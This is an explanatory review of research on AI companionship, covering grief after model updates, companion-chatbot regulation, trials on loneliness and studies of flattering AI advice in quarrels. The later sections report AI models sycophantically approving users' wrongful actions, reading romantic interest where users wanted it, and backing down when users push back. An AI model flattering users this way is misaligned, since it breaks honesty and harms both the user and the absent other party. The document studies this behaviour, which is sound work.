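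Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of companion apps' goodbyes, and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from 30 days before each change to 30 days after. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

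The company changed the product for everyone at once, so a sudden wave of unhappy events in users' lives can't explain the jump. But the percentages describe posts rather than people. Upset users may have posted several times, while contented users had little reason to post. Some of the anger was surely about losing a feature users had paid for. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. We also can't tell from a post whether someone who wrote "depressed" was ill.

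*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study based on repeated interviews with 25 Replika users. Updates and glitches damaged their trust and made the companion seem like a different character. Some users grieved and gave up the relationship.

De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people security and support. The danger he sees is that it also leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. An update can change an AI's personality overnight for millions of people, which doesn't normally happen with a friend. This creates a dilemma for any company that wants to reduce dependence, because making a model less warm may hurt the people who rely on it most.

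### Measures against dependence

OpenAI has tried to change how ChatGPT responds to people who seem too reliant on it. The replies it wants include encouraging users to keep up their relationships with other people. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 replied as desired in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The test scores only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether users became less dependent.

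California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know to be a minor to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports won't measure dependence. Other states have also passed chatbot laws. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, discusses two bills introduced there.

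China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the rules forbid services from encouraging addictive use. Platforms must remind users after two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependency and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that the rules also bar minors from having AI romantic partners or virtual relatives.

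The Chinese rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, education and customer service. This distinction may be hard to apply, because most people in the British survey who sought company or comfort from AI used general-purpose assistants. Some large Chinese platforms have been cautious, with Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspending their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect.

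Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that restrictions don't address the need that leads people to use AI companions, and that policymakers should look for ways to support those people. If much of the reliance comes from isolation, a person who closes the app after a warning will be just as isolated as before.

The British trial gives some reason to doubt the reminders. Its participants became sadder at separation while chatting for only 5 to 10 minutes a day, so they would never have seen a warning that appears after two or three hours. Most of them also believed that AI isn't conscious, so a reminder that they were talking to a machine would have told them nothing new. The evidence better supports limiting how strongly a model seeks a relationship, since the colder models produced less separation distress and users came to like them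 more over the month. Reminders might still help the small group who talk for hours. Platforms could test this by showing a random half of adult users the reminder after one hour instead of two, then comparing both groups' feelings and app use some months later.

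## Does talking to AI relieve loneliness or replace human company?

Rules that limit time with AI companions are based on the assumption that people who chat less will see others more. That may be true, but a chat could also calm someone down enough to ring a friend, and cutting it short would leave them with less company from both AI and people. The trials that compared warm and cold models can't settle this, because they had no group randomly assigned to go without AI.

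### Replacement and support

Replacement means that AI takes the place of people, for example by filling an evening that someone would have spent with a friend, or answering a question they would have asked a colleague. Support means that AI helps people cope, so that they go back to others in a better state. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a large French trial, predicts that users will eat more meals alone and meet friends less often if AI replaces people, and the opposite if AI supports its users.

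The plan also predicts that describing a worry to an AI every day may help someone resolve it, or may make them ruminate, going over the problem again and again without getting closer to a solution.

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company or closeness, while isolation means having little contact with other people. Either can occur without the other. A student who goes out five nights a week may still feel that nobody knows her. The French research centre Crédoc found that 23% of people under 40 use an AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely.

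Most of the trials measured loneliness with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or having no one close. Few also counted how often participants met with other people.

### Fifteen minutes of relief

The best evidence that AI relieves loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and three co-authors. User reviews of companion apps suggested that people felt less lonely after using them, and the researchers then ran experiments. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes one that compared several versions of a chatbot. A version instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic version reduced it slightly, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat version reduced it most. Talking to that last version for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as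 much as talking to another person.

De Freitas and his co-authors think the relief came largely from feeling heard. It can't have come just from having something to do, because everyone in that comparison chatted with a machine. In another experiment, people talked to the humanlike version for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after each conversation.

The researchers describe these reductions as momentary. A rating taken right after a conversation shows how the conversation felt, but the person may be just as lonely the next morning. A week is also too short to find out whether someone has started seeing less of their friends.

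### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) allowed more time for any benefit to build up. It randomly assigned 183 adults, recruited online, to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games were a good comparison because they also involve typing alone into an app that rewards daily visits. Participants' time-stamped screenshots showed that they did their assigned task on 6.6 days a week on average, and 85% completed the study.

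The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in scores on a social health questionnaire, which covers things like belonging to a community and enjoying time with others. But with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

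The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After one week, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, and the people playing games averaged 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end. Someone who wants company "right now" may be ready to go out and find it, as the support mechanism predicts, or the chatbot may have left them unsatisfied, and it is impossible to tell which from the questions asked.

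Some participants believed that Replika had helped their relationships with family and friends. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike believed this more strongly, with a correlation of 0.71 in the last survey, but they didn't score differently on the social health questionnaire. They may have noticed a change that the questionnaire didn't detect, or they may have been crediting a chatbot they liked. Players who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported larger effects on their social lives, which is a reason for some caution about these beliefs.

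*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that when Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

### A caring chatbot against another student

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared AI with human company directly. They randomly divided 296 first-term students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student every day, one texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

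Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who texted Sam were as lonely after two weeks as those who kept a journal, although their mood was less negative after chatting than the journal writers' was after writing. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that these quick improvements in mood didn't lead to a wider sense of belonging. Li had expected the chatbot to do about as well as a random fellow student.

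Lila Metko, who summarised the study for the newsletter BrainPost, points out that the human pairs met in person at the start. Those students knew what their partner looked like and could greet each other on campus afterwards. Some of the drop in loneliness may have come from that meeting, so the trial is stronger evidence for the value of getting to know another student than for the value of human texts over AI ones.

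Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy can't explain the result. Students were more likely to express care in return when they were texting a person, and Li suggests that this explains it. With a chatbot, she says, "you never have the chance to give something back". The researchers didn't vary how much care students gave, so this is still a guess. If Li is right, a companion that seems to need its user might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, but that apparent need also makes such companions hard to leave.

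The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. With about 100 students in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a slight benefit.

### The French trial

The only trial large enough to detect very small effects found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), half the participants (12,365 in total, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026) had at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed, saw less of friends and family, and ate more dinners alone.

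That is what we would expect if AI replaced human company, but a statistically significant effect in a trial this size can be very small. Fréget and colleagues had planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of three, an effect that size would mean one extra dinner alone every five or six weeks.

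The results were bad for loneliness, mood and time with people. Their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to, because each person answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who took the survey after a bad day could have given gloomier answers to many of them.

#### What the control group did instead

In the trial's *Questionnaire*, the researchers asked the AI group to talk each day about things like their feelings, goals and worries, and to record the days they did so. The control group only had to note each day whether they had happened to discuss anything personal with an AI. Only the AI group, therefore, had a daily exercise in self-examination.

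The exercise could have caused the harm even without the AI. A man who is mildly unhappy at work might think about it twice a week. If he has to find something personal to discuss every evening, he will probably think about it far more often, and might even if he were writing in a notebook. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out.

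Other trials give this explanation some support. Li and colleagues had the control group write one sentence a day in a journal, and the chatbot users ended up no lonelier than the journal writers. In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, people who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy with the same models. Neither comparison is exact, since writing a sentence is a much lighter task than having a conversation, but both suggest that the effects depend on what people discuss as well as on talking to an AI.

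The instructions also make the trial a poor guide to ordinary life. It measured the effects of asking a cross-section of adults to confide in AI daily. Outside the trial, most people who confide in AI do so when something is bothering them, and other people never do.

#### Expectations, question order and drop-out

Participants knew which group they were in, and the questions about AI, loneliness and solitary meals made the subject of the study fairly obvious. Someone who thinks that only lonely people talk to chatbots might start to see themselves as lonely after talking to one for a month. Expectations should distort answers about meals less than answers about feelings, but people still had to remember how often they had eaten alone.

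The order of the questions may also have had an effect. People answered the questions about loneliness before those about AI in the first survey, but after them in the second. In the second survey, anyone who had used AI during the month therefore had to say how often they chatted with it for company when nobody else was available, and whether they had an intimate, romantic or friendly relationship with an AI, before rating their loneliness. More people in the AI group than in the control group must have answered these questions, and being reminded that nobody was available could make a person feel lonelier for a few minutes. That might be enough to produce a very small effect.

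Dropout can also distort a trial's results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, sociable people might get tired of a daily chat with an AI and quit. The AI group would then look lonelier at the end than the control group, even if the AI had no effect. Suppose 80% of the control group finished but only 75% of the AI group did, and the extra 5% who quit would have scored one standard deviation lower on loneliness than the others. Their absence alone would create a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups.

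Fréget and colleagues prepared for unequal drop-out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, drop-out didn't differ between the groups, and the main analysis adjusts for how lonely each person was at the start. They also planned to trim the group with more finishers, removing either its highest or its lowest scorers until the two groups had lost equal shares. The two trims give the best and worst results possible given unequal drop-out.

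None of these problems makes it likely that daily personal chats with AI cure loneliness. The biases could hide a real benefit only if they were larger than the benefit and all worked in the same direction. The trial is weaker evidence that AI itself isolates people, because brooding and the order of the questions could explain some or all of a small effect.

### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess, according to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and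 boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026).

After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. This group also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

Few of them had been using AI for company. About 85% used it mainly for productivity, and Dolan reports that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past chats. If AI was replacing people here, it was mostly as sources of practical help. But a woman who asks ChatGPT how long to cook a lamb shoulder, instead of ringing her mother, misses the family news her mother might have shared, such as a cousin's engagement.

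Some participants described this, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned going to people for something they would otherwise have wanted from AI. About 42% reported better social interactions and another 42% reported little or no change. Some put the improvement down to spending less time on their devices, which might also have happened if the researchers had blocked a different absorbing website. Nobody in the trial gave up something else for two weeks, so the results can't separate the effect of losing AI from that of a general break.

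The break from AI had almost the same effect however long people had been using it each day. If AI simply took up time that people would have spent together, the heaviest users should have gained most. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day.

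#### How solid is the result?

The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found. When a trial has too few participants for the size of the effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so the real effect may be below 0.10 SD. The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one, although an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

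About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, probably because the bonus was $80 for keeping to the full two-week break and $5.71 for the single day. For this to explain the whole result, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That is a large difference, particularly as the analysis already adjusted for how lonely everyone was at the start. Uneven drop-out could have inflated the effect but probably doesn't explain all of it.

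An effect of expectations is harder to rule out. People who have given up ChatGPT for two weeks and keep getting surveys about how many people they have met may try harder to meet people. They may also count more carefully.

Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This is odd because participants were free to use AI again, and the account records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. The break may have left people with a habit of asking each other for help. More participants had also dropped out by then, so chance and drop-out could have affected the estimate more.

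In the French trial, adding AI made people slightly lonelier, and in this one, removing it made them slightly less lonely. The two trials used different methods and studied different kinds of use, so a single design flaw is less likely to explain both results. But participants in both trials knew what they had been asked to do. If many people believe that AI is isolating, that belief would push both results in the observed direction.

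### What surveys of users add

Surveys can include people who have used AI for years and for their own reasons. HCHE (2025), a health economics centre in Hamburg, reports on an online survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74. Those who had personal conversations with an AI at least once a week were lonelier, more isolated and more withdrawn than those who never did. People who did so one to three times a month were only slightly more isolated and withdrawn.

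As with the American children who used AI daily, the loneliest people may have turned to chatbots most. Researchers call this reverse causation, and it could explain why more AI use appears to cause more harm.

#### Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively and told it personal things. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. Many people use the service for entertainment, and role-playing with a fictional detective may have little in common with telling a chatbot about a divorce.

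Reverse causation is a serious possibility in this study too. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, so low wellbeing might have led to the chatbot use. If the chatbots had made up for missing friends, though, a small social circle should have had less effect on the wellbeing of people who used them for companionship. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

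*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up users of the same service after about a year. Initial chatbot use did not directly predict later wellbeing once the analysis accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. Users who were heavily engaged with the chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing, and the difference was mostly linked to spending less time with people in person.

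The researchers read this as evidence of replacement. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't see whether it had fallen. They also took their measures of later chatbot use and wellbeing from that survey, so the comparison has the same weakness as a one-time survey. A man whose two closest friends moved away in the spring would see fewer people, feel worse and chat more by the autumn, even if the chatbot had no effect on him.

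The follow-up also reached only 439 of the original 1,182 users, mainly because about 60% had left the website where they were recruited. People who had used the chatbots most intensively were less likely to take part again. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but they may still have missed many of the people for whom the chatbots mattered most.

#### Two measures, two answers

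Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed the same people for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which gave them the best chance of finding out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

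Both results could be correct. The broader measure is more stable, so it may miss a modest change in how someone feels, whereas the answer to one direct question may reflect a bad month. If so, chatbots might make people feel lonelier without changing how connected they are. Alternatively, the first result may be a fluke, since the analyses were exploratory and Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions.

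A third factor could also explain the first result. After a death in the family, a woman might start talking to a chatbot within days and feel loneliest several months later, once visitors have stopped coming. Her chatbot use would predict her loneliness without having caused it.

### How relief can fail to last

Short experiments find relief, and longer ones find no benefit or slight harm. Both can be true because the relief can be temporary. Suppose a man's loneliness is at 60 out of 100 every evening. A 15-minute chat lowers it to 50, but by the next evening it is back at 60. A researcher who asks him after each chat will record relief every time. Another who asks at the end of the month how lonely he has been lately will get an answer of around 60, the same as before he started.

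Suppose he used to ring his brother on some of those evenings, and the calls kept his usual loneliness at 60 rather than 65. If he chats with the AI instead, each chat can still take 10 points off, but his usual level rises to 65. He would enjoy every conversation and end the month lonelier, which is what the French participants reported on average. If the chats had replaced an hour of television rather than the calls, his usual level would have stayed at 60.

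The relief probably doesn't build up, because a chat with an AI doesn't change the person's circumstances, such as how many people he has to eat with. Messages to another student can lead to meeting for coffee, and after Li's study the students in human pairs were the most likely to keep up their daily routine. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks the relief doesn't build up because the chats lack the sense of being known by another person.

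In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, participants also got a brief lift in mood but no lasting gain. The MIT and OpenAI trial couldn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed its users overall, because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

### People with little company to lose

The effect should depend on what a person would do without the AI. Most participants in these trials had other people they could talk to. First-term students live among hundreds of people their own age, and many of the ChatGPT users had colleagues or family to ask. Dunn suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

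Osmonbekov reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to an AI chatbot in a New York pilot programme, which gives some support to the idea that talking to AI relieves loneliness. However, people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better some months later anyway. Attention from staff may also help.

Zhang and colleagues' first survey is less encouraging, because chatbot companionship didn't seem to make up for a small social circle. But its participants were mostly young adults on a role-playing service (their median age in the later study was 27). We can learn little from them about an 85-year-old who can no longer leave the house. A daily chat would mostly replace time she spends watching television, and even relief that fades by the next morning could be worth having.

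## Does flattering AI advice make people worse at resolving conflicts?

AI can affect relationships through the advice it gives after a quarrel, as well as through the time people spend with it. This advice differs from most other advice because the AI hears only one side, and bad advice can also harm someone outside the conversation. For example, if an assistant tells a man he was right to shout at his sister for being late, she may wait months for an apology.

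Hearing only one side causes trouble even when the user is honest. The man may have changed the meeting time at the last minute and not think it worth mentioning, and the assistant can't check with his sister. A friend would hear the same one-sided story, but might know the sister and remember earlier quarrels. The sister also has no way to correct the assistant, because only the man can rate its reply.

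### How often AI models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. Four of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven were models that anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The 11,587 test cases came from three sources:

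- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, which people had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

In one Reddit case, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the poster and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

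The models approved of the user's action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful statements. On the general requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. Overall, the paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 48% and 49% are probably differences in percentage points, because the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, and 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. If so, the models approved of about 87% of the actions in the general requests. If the 48% is a proportional increase, they approved of about 58%.

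The human approval rate for the Reddit cases was 0% because the researchers selected posts that people condemned, so the models could only match the human verdicts or be more lenient. The general requests give a fairer comparison, but a model that approves of an action there isn't necessarily wrong.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit quarrels, as the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They didn't know the verdict. Half read an AI reply that approved of their behaviour, and half read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with either a flattering or a critical AI, assigned at random. The flattering AI approved about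 as often as leading commercial models.

Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering advice.

| Rating | Imagined quarrels, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined quarrels, second experiment (801 people) | Real quarrels (800 people) |
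|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real quarrels, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. These effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about quarrels they had lived through.

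The first experiment also compared a warm, humanlike style with a neutral one and found that style made no significant difference to either judgment. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the advice more, but flattery affected them no more than it affected people who thought an AI had written it. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of their effect.

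### Why people preferred the flattering advice

Participants judged the advice before seeing any consequences, as do people who rate replies for AI training. Being told they were right was pleasant and required nothing of them. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the social psychologist Anat Perry says subtle flattery "makes us feel good".

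Many participants also mistook flattery for fair judgment, describing the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who think a neutral adviser has found them blameless have little reason to apologise, and in the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective.

Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences discourage companies from reducing flattery. A company that made its assistant less flattering could lose customers, while some of the benefit would go to people like the sister, who may not use the product. In the real-quarrel experiment, people were about 13% more willing to return to the flattering AI, but this was a stated intention, and nobody checked whether they would switch products.

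An experiment in which people chose directly between AIs gives this argument some support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

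But people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to flatter more, in an experiment with 1,500 people. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Competition may therefore keep assistants moderately flattering without making them ever more so. In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, people were similarly most attracted to a moderate level of warmth.

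Warning people that an AI may flatter them doesn't seem to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced trust in the AI's integrity by 0.18 SD and willingness to return to it by 0.15 SD. It had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and a benefit larger than about 0.2 SD is unlikely. A simpler banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

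### Does flattery do harm, or does criticism do good?

Cheng and colleagues compared advice that approved of people's behaviour with advice that disapproved of it. They had no group that received neutral advice or none, so the experiments can't show which kind of advice changed people's views. Suppose people rate their own rightness at 5.2 out of 7 after flattering advice and 4.2 after critical advice. If people who talk to nobody rate themselves at 4.2, the flattery is doing the harm. If they rate themselves at 5.2, the flattery has changed nothing and the critical AI has made people more willing to admit fault.

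The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral AI, and had a second model remove any leftover praise from its replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI made participants no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at considering that person's perspective, than one with the neutral AI.

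This is the closest published test to a replication, although several of the same researchers took part. It doesn't contradict the original result, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. But it suggests that part of the original gap may have come from the critical AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a control group that made decisions without AI. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with another person or how to invest, and first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the control group. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the chatbot to push them further apart.

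The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained useful information that people hadn't considered. Participants also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. People who used the more flattering chatbot did not converge, but they moved no further apart than people without AI.

None of the 30 decisions was about a quarrel with someone the participant knew. In a quarrel, the most useful missing information is often the other person's account, which the AI doesn't have. A chatbot with plenty of information about investing can correct a user's mistake about shares while flattering them, but it can't tell the man why his sister was late.

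### How well do the experiments measure conflict resolution?

Nobody observed whether participants in the live conversations later apologised or made peace. The closest evidence to actual behaviour is the letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 50% of those who received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received critical advice. But the researchers didn't send the letters, and it is easier to apologise to someone who will never read the apology.

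Being more willing to apologise isn't always better. Some people in the live conversations were presumably right about their conflicts, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. A woman who has apologised to a bullying partner for years might benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong.

The standard for the imagined quarrels was the Reddit verdict, but people often disagree with it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) had 200 participants read posts by people whom a human commenter or a model had judged to be in the wrong. Participants agreed with that judgment 62% of the time. Even when both Reddit and the model had blamed the poster, participants thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. When a model disagrees with Reddit, it may therefore be ordinary disagreement rather than flattery. Still, the 11 models sided with the poster in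 51% of cases, so ordinary disagreement probably doesn't explain all of their leniency.

In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether strangers online are the right comparison for AI. Meng points out that people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that many users see AI as a neutral outsider, so they compared it with people who had no stake in the quarrel. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They accept that close friends might respond differently, and nobody has measured whether AI flatters people more than their friends do.

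The experiments also tested only one conversation or reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems. People who talked to the flattering AI ended up about as intellectually humble as those who talked to the neutral one. That counts against the idea that flattery steadily makes people surer of themselves, but willingness to apologise wasn't one of the trial's main outcomes.

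### Do newer models flatter less?

Isley and colleagues tested whether four models newer than the 11 in the *Science* study favour their users. They gave each model the same Reddit quarrels in two versions, one told by the poster and one told as a story about someone else. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less in the poster's own version, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means no overall favouritism.

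GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Meta's older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the share of cases in which it went easier on the user was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it was harsher.

The test detects only one kind of favouritism. Both versions of a quarrel contain only the facts the poster chose to include, so a model could score 0.5 while basing its judgement on a very one-sided story. A model that was too lenient with everyone would also score 0.5.

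Evidence from real conversations is less reassuring. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted it to. Users pushed back more often when discussing relationships. Across all topics, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

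Anthropic used these patterns to create practice conversations for training new models. It then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the two models may explain some of the improvement, and Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on the opening messages from their experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend from 2024 onwards.

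These results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can reach the same verdict whoever tells the story and still spend most of its answer on points in the user's favour. It may also give a fair first answer and then back down when the user objects. The evidence doesn't show that flattery is getting worse across the industry or that it has gone away.

### Disagreeing tactfully

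Reducing flattery could make assistants seem colder, as Meng warns in a letter. Isley and colleagues tested whether advice could be considerate without taking the user's side. They had AI models rewrite critical replies to acknowledge the poster's perspective and look for common ground, while still saying that the poster was in the wrong.

Participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. People who blamed the poster also preferred the rewritten comments, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the result. Rewriting raised the ratings of AI-written replies by only 0.13 points, because those were already fairly tactful.

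Telling Claude and Gemini to be more receptive made their verdicts more favourable to the user. When the models instead wrote an answer first and then revised its tone, their replies became more tactful but their verdicts hardly changed. A company might therefore be able to make users feel understood without telling them they are right. The study measured which replies people preferred, so it doesn't show that tactful criticism leads to more apologies.

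Tact also makes flattery harder to measure. The same rewriting raised replies' scores on several common measures of sycophancy, even though the replies still blamed the poster. This affects the *Science* study's figures less, because they are based on whether a model approved of the action rather than on how warm its reply was.

### When the AI hears both sides

An AI that both parties talk to doesn't have to rely on one person's story. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested such an AI as a mediator with 164 people who played an online seller. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund for a basketball jersey, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, an untrained human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The mediators could see how much each side cared about the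 refund, the reviews and an apology.

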